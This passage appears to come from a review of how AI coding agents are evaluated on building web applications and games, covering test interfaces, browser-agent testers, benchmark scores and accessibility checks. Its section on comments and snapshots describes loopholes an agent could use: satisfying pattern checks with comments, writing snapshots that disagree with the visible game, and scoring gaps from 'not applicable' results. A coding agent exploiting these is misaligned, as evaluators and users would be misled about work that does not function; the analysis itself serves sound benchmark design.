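| `loadScenario` | Puts the game into a named state, such as one close to defeat | Ordinary play must be able to reach the state, and loading it must not produce the outcome under test |
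| `input` | Performs a player's action, such as selecting a target | It must act on the same state that drives the visible game |
| `getSnapshot` | Returns a summary of the current state | The summary must match that state |

The specification also defines how the game must reject each invalid action and which parts of its state must stay the same, much as checkpoint 9 requires the list to stay the same after a blank entry.

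The agent can organise its code and design the game's appearance as it likes. But it has to write a game whose state other programs can load and read, which most players would never ask for. The agent also learns a good deal about the tests from the interface. One scenario for a restaurant game is named `tray_with_correct_item`, so the agent can infer that the tests will involve serving an item to a customer. Zhang and colleagues keep the test scripts hidden, but agents used the interface to write dozens of tests of their own. The results therefore describe agents that know roughly what the evaluators will examine. The same agents might do considerably worse with only a short request to work from.

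### Source checks and browser checks

The suite for each game has two layers. Source checks, which Zhang and colleagues call L1, examine the code without running it. Of the 336 source checks across the 47 games, 288 search for a text pattern, such as the declaration of a required method. The 885 browser checks, called L2, run the game in Chromium without a visible window, using a viewport of 1,280 by 800 pixels. Each browser check loads the game in a new page so that it doesn't inherit state from the previous check.

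Every browser check also has a priority:

| Priority | What it covers | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | The game starts, and the test interface is available | 102 |
| P1 | Required mechanics, controls and rules | 534 |
| P2 | Additional mechanics and completeness | 249 |

A game counts as a strict success if the agent delivers it, the evaluation finishes, and the game passes every source check and every applicable P0 and P1 check. P2 checks don't affect strict success.

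One P1 check in *Diner Dasher*, the restaurant game, tests whether a player can serve a customer by dragging an item from the tray:

1. The script opens the game and loads `tray_with_correct_item`.
2. It takes a snapshot, which includes the screen positions of the item and the customer.
3. It drags the browser's mouse from the centre of the item to the centre of the customer.
4. It takes another snapshot and requires an increase in service progress or earnings.
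5. If there is an increase, it also tests whether the item has left the tray and whether the picture has changed.

Another check does the same with touch. GPT-6 Astra's version passed every source check and every P0 and P2 check, but both drags failed at step 4. A script that called `input` to serve the customer would have bypassed the mouse and might have passed.

The script takes the positions in step 2 from the game's snapshot, so if the game reports them wrongly, the mouse will pick up nothing. This happened while DeepSeek V4 Flash was building another game, *Sortie*. The agent's own 27 tests, which used the interface, all passed, and then a real drag failed. The reported positions were measured from the edge of the browser's viewport, while the game drew its items relative to a layer lower down. The agent corrected the offset and the drag worked. A failed drag therefore shows that the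 game and its snapshot don't work together, but a player, who can see where the item is, might still be able to drag it.

### A fault in the test mode

The failure of *Turbo Smash Beast*, a driving game that DeepSeek V4 Flash built, raises a similar doubt. When a script called `reset` or `loadScenario`, the game entered a test mode in which time no longer advanced by itself. The car then didn't move when the script pressed the driving controls, and checks of acceleration and coasting failed.

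The agent had tested each half of this sequence separately, but it had never loaded a scenario and then driven the car. Its tests through the interface advanced the game's clock explicitly, so they never depended on time passing naturally. It had driven the car successfully with real input, but on a freshly loaded page, where the test mode was off.

Zhang and colleagues present the case as evidence that checks should combine prepared states with real input, and they are right that separate tests missed the fault. But the agent's own driving test worked on a fresh page, which is where a player would start. Unless the game's restart button triggers the same test mode, someone who opened the game and played it might never encounter the fault. The failure is a fair measure of compliance, because the agent broke a requirement it had received in writing, but it is weaker evidence that the game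 is bad.

Requiring a test interface can thus introduce new faults. A rater playing *Turbo Smash Beast* would have had no reason to enter the test mode and might have found nothing wrong with the driving.

### Results for nine models

Zhang and colleagues tested nine models at their highest reasoning settings with full access to tools. The two OpenAI models ran in the Codex CLI harness and the rest in Claude Code. All nine delivered a game for every task.

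| Model | Strict successes out of 47 | Mean source-check pass rate | Mean browser-check pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 (55.3%) | 98.0% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 (51.1%) | 99.6% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 (44.7%) | 98.9% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 18 (38.3%) | 99.4% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15 (31.9%) | 99.6% | 85.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 (31.9%) | 97.7% | 88.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 (23.4%) | 98.8% | 84.6% |
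| Hunyuan 3 | 10 (21.3%) | 98.3% | 81.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 7 (14.9%) | 98.3% | 70.6% |

Strict success rates are much lower than the pass rates on individual checks, because a single failed core check disqualifies a game. The models all passed between 97.7% and 99.6% of the source checks, so these checks barely distinguish them. MiniMax M3, the weakest model on strict success, did slightly better on the source checks than GPT-6 Astra.

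Small differences between models mean little here, since each model built each game once. Results for individual games may be unstable. DeepSeek V4 Flash achieved 18 strict successes in Claude Code and 18 in Codex CLI, but only ten games succeeded in both, so 16 of the 47 games had a different outcome in the second harness. Some of those differences may be due to the harness, and others might have appeared if the same harness had run twice.

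Access to tools had a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues ran the same model with four sets of tools:

| Tools available | Strict successes out of 47 | Source checks passed | P1 checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 98.5% | 65.3% |
| Reading and writing files | 6 | 98.8% | 66.2% |
| Files and a syntax checker | 9 | 98.2% | 63.4% |
| Full access | 18 | 99.4% | 86.7% |

With full access, the agent could run the game in a browser and fix the faults it found. In one *Diner Dasher* run, a test with real mouse input showed that the completion screen stayed hidden, which the agent's simpler tests had missed. A syntax checker can't find a fault like that. In *Turbo Smash Beast*, the checker caught an unclosed piece of code, but acceleration and coasting still failed after the repair.

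The table also shows that passing the source checks has little to do with whether a game works. An agent that can run its game builds much better games than one that can't, but the source pass rate is nearly the same for both.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the limit on turns, where a turn is roughly one round of the model acting and receiving the result. As the nominal limit rose from 30 to 60 to 120 turns, DeepSeek V4 Flash's strict successes rose from 7 to 13 to 18, mainly because more runs finished. The number of games that reached evaluation rose from 10 of 47 to 32, and then to all 47. One 30-turn run had already passed the agent's own tests and was processing screenshots when it hit the limit.

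The main success rate counts unfinished games as failures, because the ten games that an agent can finish in 30 turns are unlikely to be a fair sample of all 47. If unfinished games are left out, the results appear to reverse, with success rates of 70%, 41% and 38%.

### Patterns in comments and reports by the agent

A source check that searches for a text pattern can find it in a comment. If the check looks for `loadScenario` and the agent has written "TODO: add loadScenario", the check may pass although the method doesn't exist. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The browser checks provide some protection because a script can't call a missing method.

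A text pattern may also reject working code that the agent wrote in an unexpected way, and one failed source check prevents strict success. Seven of GPT-6 Astra's 47 games failed at least one source check. Source checks alone could therefore explain up to seven of its 21 unsuccessful games, though some of the seven may have failed browser checks too.

Snapshots have a more basic weakness: the agent under test writes them. A snapshot could show that earnings have risen while the screen still shows the old figure. The agent could also write separate rules for the visible game and the interface, and only the interface's rules would have to be correct for the tests to pass. The specification forbids this by requiring all four methods to use the state that drives the visible game, but the agent could still violate that requirement.

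Browser evidence helps to enforce it. The evaluator can send real mouse, touch and keyboard input, and records animation frames and drawing activity. Some checks also inspect the picture, as the *Diner Dasher* check does in step 5. Not every check uses all of this evidence, and one that only calls `input` and reads a snapshot relies on the game's own report of both the action and the result.

The scoring also has a loophole. A browser check can return "not applicable" instead of a pass or a failure, which excludes it from the score. The current program doesn't prevent this for P1 checks, which cover required features. If a check returned "not applicable" because a game lacked the feature, the omission wouldn't lower the game's score.

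### What a passing reference implementation establishes

The most common way to find out whether a test suite accepts correct work is to run it on a reference implementation, a version already known to be correct. Zhang and colleagues made one for each of their 47 games. Before running the checks, they inspected each game by hand, including real user input, restarting, and whether the interface matched the visible game. All 47 passed every source check and every applicable P0 and P1 check.

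At least one game meets each set of core requirements, so when an agent's game fails, the evaluator can rule out contradictory or impossible checks as the cause.

But other correct designs may still fail a test that the reference implementation passes. For example, a version of Zeeter that shows a message at 281 characters would pass the test of its length limit, so nobody would notice that the test wrongly rejects a text box that stops at 280. A second reference implementation with a deliberately different design would be more likely to reveal the problem.

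A passing reference implementation also doesn't show that the suite rejects bad work, since a suite with no checks would pass it too. La, Jo and colleagues (2026) address the simplest version of this problem in *GameEngineBench* by also running their tests on projects with the requested feature removed. The tests must fail because of the missing behaviour, not because of an unrelated fault in the project.

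Agents wrote Liu and colleagues' tests from the code of the 46 original web projects and corrected the tests when they failed, with people taking over the cases that the agents couldn't resolve. This process made it close to inevitable that all the tests would pass on those projects, a result that Liu and colleagues treat as a sign of quality. People compared the requirements with how each project behaved, so a fault in the original could have become a requirement. The inspection by Zhang and colleagues is stronger evidence because it compared each reference game with a written specification before the checks ran.

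### Identical verdicts and missed faults

Scripted tests can be highly repeatable. La and colleagues had agents write missing features for existing projects in Unreal Engine 5, a widely used system for building games. The benchmark has 110 tasks and 1,114 tests, and a submission succeeds only if it passes every test for its task. Eleven combinations of model, settings and harness produced 1,210 submissions. When La and colleagues graded them all again on fresh machines, every verdict was the same.

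Game engines don't run identically each time, so the tests begin from fixed positions and use scripted actions. They check repeatedly until the expected state appears or a time limit expires, rather than checking once after a set wait. Even so, 10 of 11,307 individual test results changed between the two gradings. No verdicts changed, because those submissions failed some other test both times. The reference solutions were almost as stable, although one test failed twice on a busy machine and passed when repeated on an idle one.

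The tests also avoid the problem of self-reported state by reading values directly from the running engine. They can do this because the agent adds to a project whose structure already exists, typically by writing a few hundred lines. If an agent built a game from nothing, the tests would have no known structure to read from.

None of this guarantees that the tests measure the right thing. In one task, a timer should keep adding computer-controlled players during a match. La and colleagues changed a copy of the reference solution so that the timer fired only once. No players arrived after the first wave, but the copy still passed because the test only checks whether the timer is active just after the match starts. The test suites missed 17 of 567 such deliberate faults.

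Some tests examine one function or object at a time, others place objects in an artificial game world, and the deepest run a complete game session. Of 493 agent submissions that passed all the shallower tests, 209 failed at least one full-session test. A suite without full-session tests would have accepted all 209, even if its verdicts were the same on every run.

That 42% error rate is partly due to how La and colleagues divided up the work, since some tasks have few or no shallow tests. Where the suite also included tests in an artificial world, full-session tests rejected 69 of 269 submissions (26%), which is still a lot of faulty work to accept.

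Multiplayer games show why deeper tests matter. When one player injures another, a shallow test can confirm that the program calculates the damage correctly. A somewhat deeper test can confirm that the injured character loses health on the server, which holds the authoritative copy of the game. Neither test checks whether the other player's copy receives the new value. Of 348 submissions that passed every test confined to one copy of the game, 64 failed when the tests checked a connected player's copy.

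La and colleagues have better evidence than repeatability alone that the test suites are valid. Two game-development experts reviewed 195 submissions against the written requirements and, after discussing three disagreements, upheld every verdict. If the suites often gave wrong verdicts on those requirements, the experts would probably have found some. But the review can't reveal faults in anything the requirements leave out.

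The tests can also miss visual faults, because the engine runs without drawing a picture in 104 of the 110 tasks. A health bar could hold the right value and pass every time without ever appearing on the player's screen.

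## Checkpoints carried out by a browser agent

A browser agent is a model that operates a running web application as a user would. An evaluator can give it a checkpoint in plain language, without adapting a script to each application or requiring the coding agent to supply names and test interfaces. If the task is to add milk to a shopping list, the browser agent looks at the page to work out whether to press "Add" or a plus sign. The coding agent can therefore design the interface freely, without learning anything about the tests. But the evaluator has to trust a model to find the controls and, in most benchmarks, to decide whether the application responded correctly.

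### From a written task to a score

Testing checkpoint 5 of the shopping list, which concerns reloading the page, would go roughly like this:

1. The evaluator writes the task: "Add milk with quantity 2. Add bread and tick it off. Reload the page. Verify that milk still has quantity 2 and that bread is still ticked off."
2. A program starts the application in an isolated environment and opens it in a new browser session, so that nothing left over from another test can affect the result.
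3. The browser agent receives a screenshot, often with a list of the page's controls, and chooses an action, such as typing "milk" in a field. The program performs the action and returns the new state of the page. This repeats until the browser agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or actions.
4. The browser agent, or a separate model judge, compares what happened with the expected result and gives a verdict.
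5. A program combines the verdicts into a score for the application, and then averages the scores of many applications to rate the coding agent that built them.

*WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is an early example of this approach. It contains 101 requests for websites and 647 test cases, each with an operation and an expected result. For a site where people advertise their skills, one test case is to search for a particular skill, and the results should show users who have it. GPT-4o drafted the test cases, and two doctoral students revised them independently and then resolved their differences.

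WebVoyager, a browser agent running on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B, carried out the tests. It answered "yes", "partial" or "no" for each test case, and "partial" earned half a point. If it ran out of actions, a final prompt made it choose an answer. Lu and colleagues estimated that a person would need almost 11 hours to run all the test cases once, at a cost of about $378.

Among general-purpose models, DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 27.8%. To check the browser agent, people repeated the test cases by hand on websites built by three models. Three people judged each case, and a fourth resolved any disagreement. The agent's verdicts matched the human verdicts on 86.1% to 94.4% of test cases, depending on which model had built the websites.

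Most of the features didn't work, so a tester that always answered "no" would have matched the human judgments on at least 58% to 70% of the test cases. WebVoyager did considerably better than that, but it had few opportunities to wrongly fail a working feature.

### The tests in Vibe Code Bench

Vibe Code Bench, the benchmark that includes the Zeeter social network, applies the method on a larger scale. Its 100 specifications describe 24 applications for personal use, such as a habit tracker, 45 that someone might build to start a business, and 31 internal tools for companies. Tran and colleagues test the applications with 964 workflows, or user tasks, made up of 10,131 substeps. Each application has 6 to 23 workflows.

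One Zeeter workflow tests whether members can follow each other. The browser agent signs up as one member, publishes a post and signs out. It signs up again as a second member, follows the first, and checks that the post appears in the second member's feed. It then signs back in as the first member and checks that a notification about the new follower has arrived. Each workflow uses its own account names, so data from one test can't interfere with another.

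GPT-5 drafted the specifications and workflows. Two product managers then edited them one after the other, marking each test as accepted, modified or rejected. Before settling on the final version, they checked every workflow line by line to confirm that the specification contained each element tested. A language model then looked for remaining mismatches, steps that nobody could perform in a browser, and tests that depended on one another, and people corrected the problems it found.

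Faults remained even after this much review, including the Zeeter test that requires an error message that isn't in the specification. Vals AI, the company behind the benchmark, released the current version, *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), after another review found test steps that were impossible to complete or could be read in more than one way.

The evaluation program starts the application and waits up to three minutes for it to respond. Browser Use, an open-source browser agent, then attempts each workflow in a new browser session. In the March 2026 study, it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could take up to 100 actions per workflow. It marked each substep as passed or failed, and a workflow passed if at least 90% of its substeps did. The application's score is the percentage of workflows that pass.

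If an application doesn't start, all its workflows fail, which seems fair because a customer couldn't use it. A workflow also fails if the browser agent times out or stops without returning its verdicts. This rule is harder to defend, because the application may have frozen, or the agent may have run out of time navigating an application that works.

### Scores in March and December 2026

In March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of 16 models, with 61.8% on the 50 applications in the test set. Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 57.6%, and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning came last with 1.2%. The top two scores had standard errors of over four percentage points, so their order may be due to chance. Outside services made the task much harder. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.3% on applications that needed none but 29.6% on the seven that had to handle both email and payments.

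Many applications scored either very well or nothing at all. Even among the five best models, 12.8% of applications scored zero, and among the five worst, 73.2% did. The design of the tests probably contributes to this. All ten published Zeeter workflows begin with signing up, so a single fault in the sign-up form could give an otherwise good application a score of zero.

Tran and colleagues also classified the failed workflows of applications that did start:

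| Type of failure | Share of failed workflows |
|---|---|
| A feature in the specification is missing | 46.7% |
| Sign-up, login or user roles don't work | 20.4% |
| The application blocks an action it should allow | 14.8% |
| Something doesn't appear, or the tester can't move between pages | 6.0% |
| The application stores wrong data or handles an operation wrongly | 1.9% |
| Other | 10.2% |

None of the named types covers a mistake by the tester. A browser agent that overlooks a button would report a missing feature, so some of the 46.7% counted as missing may have been present. Wrong data may also be more common than the reported 1.9%, because a tester using the browser notices it only when it appears on the screen.

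By 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard with 83.5%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 80.9% and Gemini 4 Neon with 80.2%. None of the 16 models from the March study is on this leaderboard. The scoring also changed on 23 November, and a workflow now passes only if every substep succeeds. When Vals AI regraded existing applications under the new rules, all scores fell, so the rise from 61.8% to 83.5% probably understates how much the models have improved.

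### Self-testing and the correlation of 0.72

Coding agents can also use a browser to try out an application before handing it in. Across the 16 models in the March study, the number of browser actions per application correlated with the score (r = 0.72), while the number of code edits was almost unrelated to it (r = 0.09). GPT-5.2 used the browser 26.4 times per application and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex used it 9.4 times and scored 37.9%.

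This correlation doesn't establish that self-testing makes applications better, though it may well do so. A more capable model might both write better code and be more inclined to test it, in which case making a weak model test more would achieve little. Poor code could also reduce browsing, because a model has little to browse when its application won't start. The count includes visits to online documentation as well as tests. Three of the models, all with scores below 24%, had no usable vision in the browser, which could have reduced both their browsing and their scores.

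Tran and colleagues found the same correlation after controlling for how long each model worked. This rules out the explanation that models which work longer do more of everything, but not the other explanations above. The correlation is also imprecise because the sample has only 16 models. A conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.90.

Changing only a model's access to the browser would give better evidence. Tran and colleagues did something similar with vision. On 20 applications, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse without it, but Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed. The game-building experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer. The same model had twice as many strict successes with full access to tools as with only files and a syntax checker, but full access included more than a browser.

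### The choice of evaluator

A score from a browser agent depends on the model that controls it. To measure how much, Tran and colleagues had three models each build an application from each of six specifications. The resulting 18 applications had 1,401 substeps to test. Two of three human reviewers tested each application by hand, without knowing which model had built it or what the other reviewer had decided. Four models then took turns controlling the browser agent, and each tested every application once.

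The human reviewers agreed with one another on 88.6% to 93.6% of the substeps they had in common. The models' agreement with them was as follows:

| Model controlling the browser agent | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 86.0% | 86.2% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0% | 86.7% | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4% | 84.5% | 83.7% | 84.7% |
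| GPT-5.2 | 48.0% | 33.5% | 31.8% | 36.1% |

Three of the models came within a few points of the rate at which people agreed with each other. GPT-5.2 agreed with people less often than a coin toss would, which is about half the time. Random mistakes can't explain a rate that low, so its errors must have leaned in one direction. The simplest explanation is that it marked almost every substep as failed. If people passed 64% of the substeps, a tester that failed them all would agree with people on the other 36%. The published figures don't show whether this happened.

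GPT-5.2 tied for third place at building applications in the March results, but as a tester it was the only model in the study that people disagreed with on most substeps. Skill at building applications evidently doesn't guarantee skill at testing them. GPT-5.2 was also much cheaper as a tester, at about 9 cents per workflow compared with $1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an evaluator who chose a model by price or coding ability could have picked it.

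Even the 86.4% agreement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 should be read with care, because it was measured on substeps, while the benchmark's scores count whole workflows of about ten substeps each. If the tester differed from a reviewer on 13.6% of substeps at random, the two would agree on every substep of a ten-step workflow only 23% of the time. The real figure is probably much higher, because mistakes cluster. A tester that wrongly marks the login as failed will usually mark everything after it as failed too, which concentrates the errors in fewer workflows. Agreement on whole workflows would be more useful, but the study doesn't report it.

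*ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement, with its evaluator matching human experts on 99% of 1,082 test steps. The evaluator writes and runs short pieces of browser-automation code, adapting them to the application as it goes, instead of choosing one click at a time. This may be a better way to test, but 99% is also higher than the agreement between any two of Vibe Code Bench's human reviewers, which suggests that the ViBench steps left less room for interpretation. Nobody has compared the two evaluators on the same applications, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the technique.

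### Repeated runs and repeated mistakes

A model's score can change between runs because the model builds a different application or because the tester judges the same application differently. Tran and colleagues separated these two causes using six specifications and three models. First, each model built every application five times, and the browser agent tested each build once. Then they kept one set of applications fixed and had the browser agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, test the set five times.

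| Model that built the applications | Five new builds: mean score ± standard error | Same builds tested five times: mean score ± standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% ± 3.5 | 37.6% ± 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% ± 4.0 | 51.3% ± 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.7% ± 5.0 | 45.7% ± 3.0 |

Scores varied much more when the model built the application again than when the browser agent tested it again. Tran and colleagues attribute 92.5% of the variance for Gemini 3.1 Pro to generation, 92.1% for GPT-5.2 and 73.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each share is the squared standard error for generation divided by the sum of the squared standard errors for generation and testing.

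That calculation slightly understates the evaluator's share of the variance. Each new build was tested only once, so the variation between new builds already includes some variation from testing. If the two sources are independent, subtracting the testing variance leaves generation accounting for about 92%, 91% and 64% of the total. The correction matters only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the evaluator would account for over a third of the variance.

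The Gemini row also shows the risk of testing a single build. The applications that were held fixed scored almost twice as high as new builds from the same specifications. If they were an ordinary set of first attempts, judging the model by them would have greatly overestimated it.

Stable scores don't show that the tester is right. If a browser agent can't operate a certain kind of date picker, it will fail every booking that requires one, and five repetitions will produce the same wrong score five times. Such a failure is plausible, since Vals AI had to give its browser agent new tools for date pickers in February 2026.

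Consistent mistakes also don't cancel out across many applications the way random ones tend to. If the browser agent struggles with elaborate date pickers, a coding agent that often uses them would score lower than one that uses plain text fields, and testing more applications would only make the unfair difference look more certain. Finding mistakes like this requires comparing the browser agent's results with those of people or of a tester that works differently.

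### AppEvalPilot and the direction of errors

In Vibe Code Bench, people approve the tests before the browser agent runs them. AppEvalPilot, a system that Bian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Know Until You Click*, developed, writes its own. It works in three stages:

1. A language model reads the request and writes around 15 to 20 test cases, guided by a few examples and by knowledge of the field, such as how games usually work.
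2. An agent carries them out with a simulated mouse and keyboard. It sees screenshots and also reads the accessibility tree, the description of the page that a browser passes to assistive software.
3. The system compares the outcome with the expected behaviour and marks each test case as "pass", "fail" or "uncertain".

The accompanying benchmark, RealDevBench, has 194 tasks. Each consists of a short request, a list of features and sometimes materials such as images or data files. Half the tasks are for applications that mainly display content, and the rest involve analysis, data or games.

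Bian and colleagues tested AppEvalPilot on 49 applications, all built by the commercial coding agent Lovable. Three professional testers carried out every test case that AppEvalPilot had written. Measured against their results, AppEvalPilot's verdicts were 92% accurate, and its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with theirs. The testers also scored each application separately against its list of features, and AppEvalPilot's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with those. The second comparison matters because the first covers only the tests AppEvalPilot wrote, so a feature it never tested couldn't lower its accuracy.

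They ran other browser agents on the same applications, and the published figures make it possible to estimate which way each one erred. Let P be the share of test cases that people passed, T the share that the tester passed, and E the share on which they disagreed. Then:

share of test cases wrongly failed = (E + P − T) / 2

share of test cases wrongly passed = (E − P + T) / 2

People passed 65% of the test cases, which gives the following estimates:

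| Tester | Accuracy | Passed by tester | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager with Qwen2.5 | 60% | 35% | 35% | 5% |
| Browser Use with Claude | 76% | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| AppEvalPilot with Claude | 92% | 74% | about 0% | about 8% |

The estimates are rough because the pass shares are averages over applications and "uncertain" counts as a failure, as it does in Bian and colleagues' scores. But the differences are large. WebVoyager marked more than half of the working features as failed. AppEvalPilot hardly ever made that mistake, and nearly all its errors were passes for features that people had failed. Browser Use made both kinds of mistake about equally often, so its overall pass share of 63% is almost exactly right even though about a quarter of its verdicts are wrong.

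WebVoyager with Qwen2.5 matched people on 86.1% to 94.4% of the test cases in WebGen-Bench. Its agreement with people dropped to 60% on the Lovable applications, probably in part because many more of their features worked, which gave it more chances to mark a working feature as failed. The tests and applications must also differ in other ways, because with the same error rates on websites where only a fifth of the features worked, it would still have matched people less than 80% of the time. A tester's accuracy on one set of applications is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another, and a tester validated on weak applications may become less accurate as coding agents improve.

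### A browser stage after conventional tests

A browser agent can supplement conventional tests. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 20 very long tasks, including building their own versions of well-known products. Conventional tests check most of the work. For four of the products, a browser agent also tries the finished application, and for three of those the application must pass both stages. The overall result is the lower of the two, so an excellent back end can't compensate for an interface that people can't use.

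One of the products is a chat service modelled on Slack that runs on three servers and has to keep working when one crashes. The conventional tests send requests to its API, the interface through which other programs use the service, and check message order, recovery from crashes and an older chat protocol. In one run, the submission passed these backend and protocol checks, but when the browser agent opened the application, it found that users couldn't get past the registration window.

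API tests can't find this kind of failure because they never open the page. A browser agent, however, would have trouble checking that messages stay in the right order when two servers receive them at the same moment. Desai and colleagues therefore leave data integrity, ordering and security to the conventional tests and use the browser stage for layout, navigation and complete user journeys. The chat service is one example, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

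The browser stage also separates testing from judging. The browser agent works through a list of criteria, such as signing up or finding a channel, and records evidence for each. A separate judge turns the evidence into scores. People can dispute a score by examining the evidence, without rerunning the application. But the judge has only what the browser agent recorded. If the registration window had a small close button that the browser agent overlooked, the judge might have missed it too.

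### What a failed step can mean

Suppose a browser agent fails checkpoint 4 of the shopping list, which is to delete an item. The page may have no delete button, or it may have one that does nothing. It may also have a bin icon that appears only when the mouse pointer rests on an item, and the agent never moved the pointer there. In that last case the feature works and most people with a mouse would soon discover it, but the recorded result is the same as for a page that can't delete anything.

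In *WebUIProof*, Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how often testers cause this kind of failure. They compared a browser agent's verdicts with human verdicts on 100 samples and sorted the disagreements by cause. They also varied the agent's step limit.

| Outcome | Limit of 5 steps | Limit of 10 steps | Limit of 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with people | 80.0% | 84.0% | 86.7% |
| Disagreed: could not find the control | 3.3% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
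| Disagreed: page did not respond as expected | 10.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Disagreed: ran out of steps | 6.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Raising the browser agent's step limit eliminated the timeouts and improved agreement, so a tester with too few steps makes applications look worse than they are. Failures to find a control almost tripled as the limit rose, presumably because some tests that had previously run out of steps now continued until the agent looked for a control and missed it. At 15 steps, these failures caused about two thirds of the disagreements.

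Tsai and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to limited steps and trouble locating controls, not to systematic bias. That is reasonable for the timeouts, but trouble locating controls can itself be a systematic bias. A browser agent that misses unlabelled icons will probably miss them in every application that uses them. Guo and colleagues had people mark every control in their designs partly because missing a single small, unlabelled button can change the outcome of a test.

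Timing creates a similar problem. A browser agent may take its screenshot just before a new item appears and conclude that adding the item failed. *WebTestBench* found that models searching for faults in web applications raised many false alarms, in part because they mistook changes on the page for malfunctions. The models also lost track of what they had done as tests grew longer. Such mistakes may be concentrated in a small number of difficult tests. In *EvoWeb* (2026), people couldn't judge 39 of the 300 test runs from screenshots alone, and those 39 runs produced 24 of the 37 disagreements with people.

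Since November 2026, Vibe Code Bench has had a second model review every failed check against the screenshots, the state of the page and the record of the browser agent's actions. A failure counts only if this evidence supports it. Vals AI introduced the review to remove failures caused by the tester, and it should remove many of them. For example, if one screenshot was taken too early, a later one may show the new item.

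The review covers only failures, however, so it doesn't correct checks that the browser agent wrongly passed. It would greatly improve the results of a tester like WebVoyager, which mostly errs by failing features that work, but would correct almost nothing for one like AppEvalPilot, whose mistakes are nearly all wrong passes.

Missing features are also difficult to confirm from a recording. If the browser agent presses "Delete" and the item stays on the list, the screenshots show that something is wrong. If the agent reports that there is no delete button, they show only that no button was visible where it looked. A strict reviewer would reject that failure for lack of evidence, which would credit some applications with features they don't have, while a lenient reviewer would accept it and still count hidden buttons as missing. Missing features made up almost half of all failures in March,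 so this choice could noticeably affect the scores. Retesting a random sample of passed and failed checks by hand would show how large each kind of error is.

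## Accessibility audits of agent-built websites

If a browser agent can find a delete button in a screenshot, a sighted person with a mouse probably can too. But a blind person needs the button to have a name that a screen reader can announce, and someone who can't use a mouse needs to be able to reach it with the keyboard. Checkpoints for these needs usually come from WCAG, whose requirements are called success criteria and each have a number and a level. Audits normally cover levels A and AA, which together contain 55 criteria in the current version, WCAG 2.2.

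### From a success criterion to a checkpoint

A success criterion applies to any web page, so an auditor has to turn it into tests of particular content. Each checkpoint in *Checkpoints Overview*, a guide from Deque, which makes accessibility-testing tools, has a "must" statement, ordered test steps and, for some tests, instructions for using a screen reader. One criterion can have several checkpoints because Deque typically separates failures by type of content.

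Colour contrast comes closest to a purely mechanical test. Criterion 1.4.3 requires a ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)*, an explanation from the body that publishes WCAG, gives the formula:

contrast ratio = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Suppose the shopping list shows quantities in a mid-grey whose red, green and blue values are all 119 out of 255, on a white background:

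1. Divide the value by 255, which gives 0.467.
2. Convert the result to linear light: ((0.467 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 = 0.1845. (Very dark values need a different conversion.)
3. Add the three channels with weights of 0.2126 for red, 0.7152 for green and 0.0722 for blue. The weights sum to 1 and the channels are equal here, so the luminance is 0.1845.
4. Calculate the ratio: (1 + 0.05) / (0.1845 + 0.05) = 4.48.

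The text fails because W3C doesn't allow rounding up to 4.5. With values of 118, the ratio would be 4.54 and the text would pass, although hardly anyone could see the difference. W3C set the threshold by taking an older standard's minimum for normal vision, 3 to 1, and multiplying it by 1.5 to allow for the loss of contrast sensitivity that goes with 20/40 vision, which is typical at about age 80.

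Even this checkpoint needs some judgement, because the criterion has exceptions. Large text needs a contrast ratio of only 3 to 1, and logos, pure decoration and inactive controls have no minimum. A greyed-out "Add" button is therefore exempt, but ticked-off items in pale grey must meet the minimum because the shopper can still read and untick them. Text over a photograph also needs judgement, because it has no single background colour for a program to use.

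Checkpoint 6, on names for form fields, comes mainly from criterion 4.1.2 (Name, Role, Value). A program can confirm that each field has a name, but a name like "field 1" doesn't help the shopper. Criterion 2.4.6 covers whether a label describes the field's purpose, and judging that requires an understanding of the page.

For checkpoint 8, on keyboard use, the tester has to operate the page:

1. Reload the page and put the mouse aside.
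2. Press Tab to reach the item field, type "milk", move on to "Add" and press Enter.
3. Move to the tick box for milk and press Space.
4. Move to the delete button and press Enter.
5. Move forwards and backwards through the page to confirm that no control holds on to the keyboard focus, the position where the next keystroke will act.

The same steps also provide evidence for other criteria, such as whether focus stays visible and where it goes after the milk disappears. A snapshot of the page isn't enough to check these. *Flow-A11y* (Fliti, Kokorina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pop-up dialog. A code scan can confirm that the dialog has a name, but not that focus moves into it when it opens and returns when it closes.

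### What a rule-based checker can decide

A rule-based checker applies fixed rules to a page's code and computed styles. Deque's axe-core is one of the best known. Two studies show how much of an expert audit it can reproduce.

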